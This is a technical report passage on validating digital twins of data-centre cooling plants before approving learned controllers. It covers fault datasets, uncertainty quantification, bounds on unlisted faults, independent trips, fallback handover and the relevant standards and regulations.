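Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the plant's actual control hardware to a simulated plant. Engineers can cut the control hardware's power, delay its messages or restart it halfway through an episode to see how it responds. This suits control failures like the one behind the 2026 outage in the Netherlands. The pumps and exchangers are still simulated, so the test provides no evidence that the fouling model is right.

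### Public fault datasets

A developer without a test building can use published data in which each record is labelled with the fault present. *A labeled dataset for building HVAC systems* (Granderson, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest collection, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and its partners. The collection covers 257 fault cases in seven types of system, with about 8 billion data samples. Most of the simulated cases run for a full year.

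One of the seven systems is a chiller plant whose faults resemble those of the example plant. To imitate fouling in a cooling tower, the team multiplied the heat-transfer coefficient by 0.95, 0.80 or 0.65. Multiplying by 0.65 would reduce the example exchanger's UA from 400 to 260 kW/K, close to the worked case of 250. The team also offset a chilled-water sensor's reading by up to 2 °C in either direction and held a three-way valve at 50% or 75%.

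However, most of the data came from simulations, so a twin that matches them may share their mistakes, such as holding the water temperature constant when the valve sticks. The collection also models fouling in different ways. Severe water-side fouling in a cooling coil halves both the heat transfer and the maximum water flow, while the cooling-tower fault changes only the heat transfer. A twin could therefore match the cooling-tower data without modelling blocked flow.

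Granderson and colleagues used four test facilities to generate data and to develop and check their models. They list air handlers, fan coils, fan-powered air terminals and rooftop units at these facilities, so the physical evidence is most direct for that equipment. The air-handler and fan-coil simulations are also limited because, as Chahine and Noura report, they used typical weather years for Chicago and Des Moines, which leave out extreme heatwaves.

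Records from working buildings are more realistic but harder to use. *A dataset for fault detection and diagnosis of an air handling unit* (Ahern, O'Sullivan and Bruton, 2023) contains readings taken every 15 minutes at an industrial site, but some periods are missing and there is no record of which faults were present. *A semi-labelled dataset for fault detection in air handling units* (Wang, Eum and colleagues, 2024) contains hourly readings from a large South Korean office, covering November to May. Experts labelled part of this data as normal or as one of five faults. In the example plant, a stuck sensor can overheat the servers in 200 seconds, so the readings in both datasets are too far apart to confirm how that fault unfolds.

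According to *Fault-class coverage–aligned combined training for AFDD of AHUs across multiple buildings*, fault detectors developed on simulated data often perform worse in real buildings, and laboratory data also lack much of the variation caused by weather and occupants.

### Replayed incidents and expert bounds

If a fault has already occurred in the plant, engineers can replay it in the twin. They give the twin the recorded weather, load and commands, switch on the fault at the time it occurred, and compare the simulated temperatures with the measured ones. Chen and colleagues describe replaying recorded control actions as the common way to validate a twin against an operating plant, but they note that such data cover only the conditions the plant went through.

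The replay has to use the recorded commands. If the engineers let the controller run freely in the twin, feedback will bring the supply back to 31 °C even when UA is badly wrong, and the error will appear only in the facility water temperature.

An incident can also have more than one explanation. Suppose the server supply reached 33.5 °C during a heatwave at full load. An exchanger fouled to 250 kW/K with facility water at 29.5 °C would produce that temperature, as would one at 286 kW/K with facility water at 30 °C. An engineer who adjusts the fault until the curves match has chosen one explanation without testing it. A reliable record of the facility water temperature would settle the question, and so would predicting a second incident without further adjustment.

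Where there are no measurements, the engineers can only ask experts on the equipment for the smallest and largest plausible values. Their estimates are weak evidence, and ranges that reflect their real uncertainty can be wide. In EDF's model of steam-generator clogging, ranges suggested by experts produced a first forecast too vague to use. Wide ranges are still useful because they show which quantities are worth measuring.

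### One fault from code to violation rate

The model of the stuck mixing valve needs three checks, which engineers call verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification means checking whether the software solves its equations correctly. Validation means checking whether those equations describe the real plant well enough for the intended use. Uncertainty quantification means working out how far the remaining uncertainties could change the answer.

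If the valve sticks when the load is Q₀ and the server supply is at 31 °C, the supply at a later load Q settles at

$$T_{\text{supply}} = T_{\text{cold}} + (31-T_{\text{cold}})\,\frac{Q}{Q_0}.$$

UA cancels out, so fouling does not affect this fault as long as the fouling stays constant while the valve is stuck. With cold water at 26 °C and a load that rises from 400 to 1,000 kW, the twin should settle at 38.5 °C. The heat entering the facility water should equal the heat leaving the servers, and halving the time step should hardly change the result.

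For validation, the operators hold the real valve in place at 400 kW and let the load rise to 480 kW. The equation predicts 32.0 °C, and the rival model with frozen facility water predicts 31.2 °C. The operators can therefore distinguish the two while keeping the temperature 1 K below the limit.

Suppose the thermometer shows 31.9 °C. A standard for heat-transfer simulations from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, V&V 20, compares the error E, which is the simulated value minus the measured one, with the combined uncertainty of the comparison:

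$$u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2+u_{\text{input}}^2+u_{D}^2}.$$

The three terms are the uncertainties from the numerical solution, the simulation's inputs and the measurement. If they are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.2 K, u_val is about 0.3 K. The correct model's error of 0.1 K is well within that. The rival's error of −0.7 K is more than twice u_val in magnitude, so the engineers have good reason to reject it. The test does not prove that the correct model holds at 1,000 kW, but the physics of mixing gives a reason to expect that it does.

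The engineers are still uncertain about how often the valve sticks, how long it stays stuck, and how many of those stuck hours end above 33 °C. The twin can estimate the third if they stick the valve at many random times and repeat the runs with different load patterns and cold-water temperatures. The load has to rise by 40% to cause a violation when the cold water is at 26 °C, but only by 29% when it is at 24 °C, because the valve was mixing in more warm water when it stuck. This fault is therefore more dangerous in mild weather, unlike fouling.

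| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Valve sticks | Once in 20 years | Once in 5 years |
| Time until someone frees it | 2 hours | 24 hours |
| Share of stuck hours above 33 °C | 5% | 30% |

Multiplying the low values gives 0.005 hours (18 seconds) of violation a year, and multiplying the high values gives 1.4 hours. All three are unlikely to be at their extremes together, so the engineers draw them at random repeatedly and calculate each result. If the draws are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results lie between about 1 and 25 minutes a year. A report should give that range and the assumptions behind it, because a single average would hide how little anyone knows about the valve.

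Chen and colleagues distinguish this kind of ignorance, which more data can reduce, from variation that remains even when the model is right. Better maintenance records would narrow the 1-to-25-minute range, but a valve that sticks once a decade would still cause no violations in most years. To separate the two, the engineers can fix one set of unknown values, simulate many years of random events with it, and then repeat the process with another set.

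Changing the values in the table would not have revealed the error in the frozen-water model. In that model, a violation requires the load to rise by more than 800 kW, which almost never happens in this plant, so the estimated violation rate would be close to zero, with little apparent uncertainty. If a test has not yet ruled out a rival set of equations, the engineers should run both sets and report both results.

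Validation also has to continue after the twin enters service. Chen and colleagues, drawing on the US National Academies' 2023 report on digital twins, say that a twin must keep checking whether its model still matches the physical system. But automatic updates can make a twin worse. If the supply sensor drifts and the software keeps refitting UA to its readings, the sensor's error will appear in the model as a change in the exchanger. Chen and colleagues describe a design that applies each update to an idle copy, tests the copy on new data, and replaces the live model only if the copy passes. For a twin used to approve controllers, that test should include the fault cases as well as the latest healthy readings.

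### The dispute over fidelity

Developers of learned controllers disagree about whether they can rely on simulation. Meta argues that its physics-based simulator can train a controller on "all possible scenarios", including those missing from historical data. The company says this makes the controller more reliable in unusual events and quicker to install in new data centres, which have no historical data.

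Zhan and colleagues, who include researchers from the data-centre company Global Data Solutions, take the opposite view. They say that simulators of server rooms are laborious to calibrate and still have "unavoidable large sim-to-real gaps", so policies trained in them can hardly be deployed. Airflow in a server room is complex and depends on which servers are busy. Their system therefore learns only from plant records.

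The records covered 20 months in one server room and 15 in another, at five-minute intervals, with about 100 measurements and settings in each record. A neural network first learned how each room responds. Its structure reflects which sensors and cooling units are near each other. It was trained to predict the room's changes both forwards and backwards in time, with a penalty when the two predictions were inconsistent, which helps it learn from limited data. The controller then learned to set the fan speed and water valve of every cooling unit. Its training rewarded low energy use, penalised high temperatures and discouraged actions far from those in the records.

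The operator first let the learned controller run four cooling units in each room, then six, then all ten or eleven. The 14–21% saving is in the cooling units' energy use per unit of server energy, compared with the existing PID controllers at similar loads. It excludes the chillers and pumps, though the water temperature and pump frequency stayed steady when the learned controller took over. Zhan and colleagues built a small test room with 22 servers, where two rival learning methods saved energy but let the air get too warm. Their own method kept the air within the temperature limit in every six-hour run.

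These results are strong for ordinary operation but much weaker evidence about faults, because the experiments varied the load, the number of units under control and the training method, but not the equipment. The 2,000 hours without a violation are also far from independent, since they were consecutive hours in the same two rooms. Even if they were independent, the 3/n rule would only put the violation rate below 0.15%, or about 13 hours a year.

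Plant records also contain few examples of rare faults. A fault that begins once in ten years has about a 12% chance of beginning during 15 months of records. If it does, the records contain one example, in one season, under the old controller. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that records made under conventional controllers cover a narrow range of conditions. Keeping the new controller close to recorded actions is sensible in a healthy plant, but during a fault the right action may be one the old controller never took.

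Meta's live pilot is evidence against the claim that controllers trained in simulation can't be deployed. But "all possible scenarios" can only mean those that the simulator's equations can represent, and Meta describes inputs such as weather, server load and setpoints, not broken components. The simulator's error also depends on the operating condition. A simulator may predict a hall's average temperature to within 0.5 K and still be off by 6 K when a valve sticks. Holding the real valve in place for an hour would expose this error, which would not show up in 15 months of fault-free records.

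## What a simulation-based approval can claim, and how the remaining faults are guarded against

Checking the twin makes its results under the listed faults more credible, but the real plant will also develop faults that are not on the list. The twin can't simulate these unlisted faults, yet an approval has to cover the hours when one is present.

### The residual-risk inequality

Let L be the set of listed conditions, including healthy operation and the listed combinations, and let u be the share of hours in which at least one unlisted fault is present. An unlisted fault can at worst cause a violation in every hour it is present, so

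$$V_{\text{plant}} \;\le\; \sum_{c\in L} p(c)\,v(c) \;+\; u .$$

Suppose the sum computed from the twin is 0.01%, and unlisted faults are present 0.2% of the time, or about 17.5 hours a year. The plant's violation probability is then at most 0.21%. A better controller or a longer simulation can only reduce the 0.01%. If nobody knows what the unlisted faults do, the twin alone can't support any figure below 0.2%, though the true rate may be far lower because most faults cause no violation.

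An independent trip can reduce the last term. A trip is a simple device that reads its own sensor and forces the plant into a safe state when the reading crosses a threshold, here by shutting down the servers. If it fails once in every 100 times it has to act, the term becomes 0.002 × 0.01 = 2×10⁻⁵, about ten minutes a year. By the 3/n rule, 300 successful tests under realistic conditions would support that failure rate with 95% confidence.

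The multiplication is valid only if unlisted faults don't make the trip more likely to fail. Suppose the trip shares the controller's supply sensor, and a tenth of the unlisted-fault hours involve that sensor, perhaps because a technician loaded the wrong conversion table after replacing it. The trip then fails in all of those hours, and the term becomes

$$0.002\times(0.1\times 1 + 0.9\times 0.01) \approx 2.2\times10^{-4},$$

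eleven times as much. A separate sensor calibrated against the same faulty reference would have the same weakness.

Even channels with separate sensors may fail together. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that if two independently built channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, the pair will generally fail more often than once in a million, because some demands are difficult for both. But if the second channel is so simple that it may have no design faults, they prove that the probability of both channels failing is at most the first channel's failure probability times the probability that the second has a design fault. This is a good reason to use a simple hard-wired trip instead of a second neural network, although the proof leaves out hardware failures, which an operator would have to add.

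Littlewood and Rushby also warn that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise duplicated system. They cite an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008, caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from angle-of-attack readings.

A trip can also act when it shouldn't. If the facility pump in the example plant stops, the supply water warms by 0.05 K per second, so a trip set at 32.5 °C acts ten seconds before the water reaches the limit. But the 50-year heatwave also brings the healthy plant to 32.5 °C, and the trip would then shut down servers that were in no danger.

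### Doubt about the twin itself

The inequality treats the twin's figures for listed faults as correct. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, show how much difference a small doubt can make. Suppose the assessors are confident, with probability 1 − x, that the violation probability is no higher than y. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the probability is exactly y if they are right and 1 if they are wrong, so the overall probability is at most

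$$(1-x)\,y + x .$$

If the twin supports y = 0.01% and the assessors are 99% sure of its assumptions, the bound is 1.01%. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt about the assumptions, which is larger than either the twin's result or the allowance for unlisted faults.

Bishop and colleagues examined an informal argument they had met in practice, in which engineers who are very confident of a strong claim treat a weaker one as certain. For example, if assessors are 99% confident that a failure probability is below 10⁻⁵, their remaining 1% of doubt still allows a probability of about 10⁻², ten times higher than the 10⁻³ they might think it safe to use. To use 10⁻³, their doubt would have to be smaller than 10⁻³.

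They acknowledge that this conservatism can be very severe until there is extensive evidence of operation without failure. It allows for the possibility that a wrong twin leads to a violation every hour, which an operator would soon notice in a running plant. An independent trip also helps, because a 1% doubt about the twin multiplied by a 1-in-100 chance that the trip fails contributes only 10⁻⁴.

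Doubts about an approval's assumptions also accumulate. Assessors who are 99% sure of each of 20 independent assumptions can be only 82% sure that all 20 hold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes the same problem in arguments about AI misuse, where calculated confidence can fall towards zero in a realistic case. It also notes that existing ways of calculating confidence, such as multiplying the confidences or adding up the doubts, sometimes give only approximate or conservative values. In the example above, adding up the doubts gives a total doubt of 20%, compared with 18% from multiplying.

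### Estimating the share of unseen fault types

The hardest number to justify in the inequality is u, because it describes faults that nobody has listed. A plant's fault log provides some evidence, through a method that Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War and that I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next event will be of an unseen type is

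$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where n is the number of recorded events and f₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once.

An event that is the only one of its type in the log would look new compared with all the others. If a log of 500 fault events contains 12 such events, about 2.4% of future events should be of a new type.

This figure is a share of events, while u is a share of time. If the plant has 100 fault events a year and each lasts seven hours on average, the new types would be present for about 17 hours a year, or 0.2% of the time. New types may last longer than familiar ones, because nobody knows what to look for.

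The 2.4% is also imprecise. *STADS* (2018), which uses the method to estimate the remaining risk after software testing, cites a proof that its mean squared error is less than 1/n. For 500 events, this only guarantees a typical error below 4.5 percentage points. A standard upper bound that holds with probability at least 1 − β is

$$\frac{f_1}{n} + (1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\beta)}{n}} .$$

With β = 0.05, it gives about 25%, ten times the estimate. The plant would then have to allow for unlisted faults 2% of the time.

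The formula for the bound assumes that the engineers choose n in advance. If they recalculate the bound after every event and stop once the result is acceptable, it no longer holds with the stated confidence. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that remains valid however often someone checks it. The paper tests this bound on records of AI coding assistants, with failures sorted into 538 types. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that the next session had less than a 10% chance of containing a new type of failure. A cooling plant may have fewer fault types, but it also produces far fewer records.

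Several assumptions matter more for a plant than the choice of formula:

- **Independent events from the conditions of future operation.** One power cut can produce twenty related log entries, equipment ages, and a new controller may cause faults that the old one never did. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between test and operating conditions, but only if its size is known. Logs borrowed from other plants rarely meet that requirement.
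- **A chance of detecting every fault.** Drift that nobody notices never enters the log. When Li and colleagues use an imperfect automatic detector, they require every true failure to have some chance of a reliable check. In a plant, random calibration visits could provide this for sensors.
- **A sensible definition of a type.** If seven of the 12 single events were biases in different sensors, merging them into one type would leave five single types and lower the estimate to 1%, although the plant hasn't changed.

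In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) use data from wearable motion sensors to show how the definition of a state affects measured coverage. They measured the poorly covered share of operation, meaning the share in states that had occurred fewer than a chosen number of times. They divided 14 activities by the sensor's tilt to get 44 states, then divided those by intensity of movement to get 78, and the poorly covered share rose each time. With a still finer definition, about 95% of operation fell in states seen fewer than five times.

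Defining fault types by the plant's defences would be more useful than defining them by component names. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the existing countermeasures would not deal with it. Two sensor biases would then belong to one type if the same check catches both. Operators should choose a definition before they start counting.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes that certification companies set thresholds for the Good–Turing estimate and that certificates state the conditions under which the guarantee holds. A plant certificate could likewise state the log used, the definition of a type and the upper bound.

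### Limits, sensor checks and unfamiliar inputs

The estimate of u may be ten times too low, so operators need guards that work even against faults nobody identified in advance. Each type of guard catches some omitted faults and misses others.

Limits on permitted actions guard against wrong commands, whatever causes them. Suppose the software caps the facility water temperature that the controller can request at 30 °C. If the supply sensor sticks at 26 °C, the controller can still request at most 30 °C, and a clean exchanger at full load then supplies the servers at 32.5 °C. The cap barely restricts a healthy plant, which needs warmer facility water only when the load is below 400 kW. But it does not protect against faults that change what a command does. With the exchanger fouled to 250 kW/K, water at 30 °C gives a supply temperature of 34 °C, and a stuck mixing valve does not respond to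 the command at all.

Limits on future readings are harder to enforce. Luo and colleagues tolerated small violations of these limits, and in one trial the learned controller stayed within them about as often as the rule-based one did. The team had at first set some limits too tightly, so both controllers broke them. A guard that reacted to every small violation would have interrupted normal operation.

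Sensor plausibility checks flag impossible values, sudden jumps, frozen readings and disagreements between sensors. They catch a short circuit or a lost message even if the twin never included it. They can catch a slow drift within the normal range only by comparing sensors, and even then they miss a drift shared by all the sensors. They also miss fouling or a stuck valve while the readings remain accurate.

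The DeepMind, Google and Trane team had automatic checks for many data problems during operation. They found others only by watching the controller closely or noticing that the building had reverted to its old rules. Darvishi, Ciuonzo and Rossi (2023), in *A Machine-Learning Architecture for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Accommodation*, propose more elaborate software for digital twins, which can identify a faulty sensor and replace its reading with an estimate. They tested it on three real datasets, but with artificial faults, so the results are weaker evidence about faults that nobody thought to generate.

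An unfamiliar-input detector compares the whole set of readings with those from training. It can catch some faults that pass simpler checks, such as a supply sensor that reads low, which makes the calculated load disagree with the power meter. It can also detect fouling if the training data contained only clean exchangers. But it too misses an error shared by all four temperature sensors, and it may raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as a newly cleaned exchanger.

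A detector that raises no alarms is weak evidence that the tests were complete. Pal and colleagues point out that such detectors score individual inputs during operation, but don't estimate beforehand how much of the operation will fall in poorly covered conditions. The detector can also score many rare states as ordinary even though the controller has had little training in them.

### Handing over to a fallback controller

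When a guard detects a problem, something else has to run the plant. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the rule-based controller was the default, and the learned controller could act only after the building's operator flipped a switch. As described earlier, control returned to the rule-based controller automatically after a broken limit or a missing action. The developers or Trane could also disable the learned controller if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to flip the switch again before the learned controller could resume.

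This protects against strange decisions by the neural network, including those caused by faults missing from its training. It does not protect against a loss of cooling capacity, which limits both controllers equally. If the fallback relies on the same low-reading supply sensor, it will overheat the servers too. A fallback that ignores this sensor and requests water at 27 °C would avoid that error but would use more chiller energy.

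In *Contract-Based Runtime Monitoring for a Smart House Digital Twin*, Naeem, Seceleanu and Seceleanu built a small prototype that uses a twin as the fallback. The prototype has a temperature sensor, a fan, a warning light and a buzzer. A program called a runtime observer checks the system against contracts, each of which pairs an assumption about the inputs with a guarantee about the outputs. One contract requires the fan to run above 30 °C, and another forbids sudden jumps in the temperature reading.

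If an assumption fails, the observer replaces the measured temperature with the twin's prediction. If a guarantee fails, it switches control to a neural network trained to imitate the normal controller. In the fault tests, the observer detected violations within one sampling cycle.

This works best for missing or impossible readings, the kind of fault the team simulated by deleting parts of the temperature record. A sensor can drift slowly without breaking the contract on jumps. The twin was also trained only on normal operation, and its temperature model uses the last three temperatures but not whether the fan is on, so its predictions could diverge from the room's actual temperature during a long sensor failure. Naeem and colleagues present it as an initial prototype and plan a fuller test of its accuracy and detection speed.

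The prototype can return control automatically after a period without contract violations. An intermittent fault could then make it switch back and forth, so a cooling plant would be safer with a manual restart like Trane's, at least until someone finds the cause.

### Testing handover from a bad state

A fallback controller that works well from normal conditions may fail when it takes over in abnormal ones. Chandra Shekar and colleagues accounted for this in their J-turn test by requiring the learned controller to have settled the car by the time it returned control. For the last half-second, the car's rotation had to stay below 20° per second and its sideslip, the angle between where it pointed and where it was going, below 15°. The original training objective did not include this requirement, and 20 trials failed only because they did not meet it.

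In the example plant, suppose the supply sensor sticks at 26 °C and the facility water rises to 31 °C. The fallback ignores the broken sensor and asks for water at 27 °C, but a chiller has to restart first, which takes three minutes. Until the cold water arrives, the supply temperature follows

$$T(t) = 33.5 - 2.5\,e^{-t/250},$$

with t in seconds since the fault began.

| Handover after the fault | True supply at handover | Time left before 33 °C | Highest supply temperature |
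|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 31.0 °C | 400 s | 32.3 °C |
| 1 minute | 31.5 °C | 340 s | 32.5 °C |
| 5 minutes | 32.75 °C | 100 s | 33.1 °C |

The fallback passes if a check detects the fault within a minute, but fails if the checks run only every five minutes. Its instructions are the same in all three cases. Testing it only from 31 °C would miss this difference.

Tests of the fallback should start from equipment settings that limit what it can do, as well as from high temperatures. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, a chiller could not switch on and off more than once in two hours. If a learned controller had just turned a chiller off, a fallback bound by the same rule might be unable to restart it when needed. Engineers can collect such states by saving the plant's condition shortly before each failure in their rare-event searches, and can then run the fallback from them.

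Published trials provide little evidence about handovers between controllers. Luo and colleagues switched controllers daily but excluded the two hours after each handover from their energy comparison. This sensibly kept one controller's effects out of the other's score, but those hours matter most for testing a handover.

### Staged deployment and retesting

Operators can limit the damage from omitted faults by introducing the controller gradually. Zhan and colleagues began with four cooling units in each room before moving to all of them, and an operator could also start with low loads and mild weather. A gradual rollout catches wiring mistakes, other faults that are already present, and basic mismatches between the twin and the plant. It is unlikely to catch rare faults, because a fault that begins once in ten years has about a 2.5% chance of beginning during a three-month trial. Slow fouling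 may also be harmless until the operator starts using the controller in summer.

Retesting catches faults discovered since the approval. After an incident, engineers can add the fault to the list, repeat the tests and look for related faults in other equipment. They should also retest after recalibrating sensors, replacing equipment or changing software. During the DeepMind and Google trials, technicians changed the program that passed the learned controller's commands to the equipment several times. Such a change could invalidate an approval even if nobody retrained the controller. Retesting misses changes that nobody records, including ordinary wear.

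A controller that retrains daily needs an automatic test. Luo and colleagues found that their early neural networks' predictions hardly changed with the controller's actions, so they wrote a few dozen checks of whether the predictions responded sensibly. One checked whether the network predicted wasted energy when too many chillers ran at low load. The combined score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. These checks tested what the network had learned about normal operation, and an approval would need similar automatic tests with injected faults.

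### What standards, law and regulators require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it for the process industries. Both require a hazard analysis to determine how reliable each safety function must be. IEC 61508 expresses this reliability as a safety integrity level. At level 2, for instance, a rarely used function may fail in between one in 1,000 and one in 100 demands. IEC 61508 also lists hardware faults, such as stuck signals and drift, that designers must consider within the safety system. This list is the closest thing to a prescribed fault list, but it covers the protective equipment, not a simulation of the plant around it.

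Bishop and colleagues found that the 2000 edition of IEC 61508 gave no guidance on how confident an assessor must be that a system reaches its safety integrity level. Under IEC 61511, an operator may not assume that an ordinary control system not built to the standard fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years. A learned controller that sets temperatures would normally be part of such a system. The safety case could then not claim a lower rate, however well the controller performed in a twin, and any further protection would have to come from elsewhere. Data centres may fall outside the standard's scope, but the rule is a sensible precedent.

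The international work on AI is less specific. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts uses of AI by how closely they affect a safety function, and AI technologies by how far existing safety methods can deal with them. It offers only guidance, but the planned specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to add requirements.

The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure (which can include data centres), road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect people or infrastructure but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. An AI-based emergency trip would fit this description better than a controller that saves cooling energy, so a plant's learned controller may well fall outside the high-risk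 rules.

If the rules do apply, the provider must manage known and reasonably foreseeable risks, test against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, and make the system resilient to errors and faults. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve resilience, but it doesn't specify which faults to test. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category.

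Nuclear regulators put more emphasis on independent checking. The UK's 2006 Safety Assessment Principles, which Bishop and colleagues quote, call for a team independent of the supplier to examine the finished software and for an independent assessment of the test programme. Other measures must compensate for any weaknesses in the production process. In a joint 2024 paper, the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators set out principles for using AI, but no detailed test requirements.

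None of these documents prescribes a list of plant faults that a digital twin must contain. The operator has to draw up the list and persuade an assessor that it is adequate.

### How much weight simulation can bear

There is a strong practical argument for using simulation as the main evidence. Showing from operation alone that violations occur less than once in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of running the same controller without a violation. Operators cannot wait that long, and they should not deliberately overheat a working data centre. A twin can reproduce dangerous combinations of conditions in an afternoon and repeat them after each retraining.

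The opposing view is that simulation should only support other evidence, because its errors affect every episode. If the valve model is wrong, running a million episodes does not correct it. The formula from Bishop and colleagues quantifies this objection. Doubt about the twin sets a minimum on the violation rate that assessors can claim, however many episodes they run. To claim one violation in 100,000 hours, they would need to be more than 99.999% sure of the twin. The published comparisons between twins and faulty equipment are mostly a few days of tests on a few faults, which is far too little to justify that confidence.

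The history of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, suggests a way to settle the disagreement. Its main protection system used about 100,000 lines of software and was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. In the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler, hard-wired second system could support a stronger reliability claim. The regulators accepted the less strict limit on the basis of the production process and extensive analysis of the software. Extensive testing under representative conditions later supported it.

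A cooling plant could do the same, using the twin to support a modest claim about the learned controller and an independent trip to provide most of the protection.

Simulation can also support a comparison with the old controller. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) study how to combine statistical evidence with claims that a new system is at least as good as an existing one. The absolute failure rate would come from the old controller's operating record, and the twin would only have to show that the new controller is no worse. Like the risk ratio used in aviation, this comparison is less sensitive to simulation errors that affect both controllers, but not to those that affect only the learned one.
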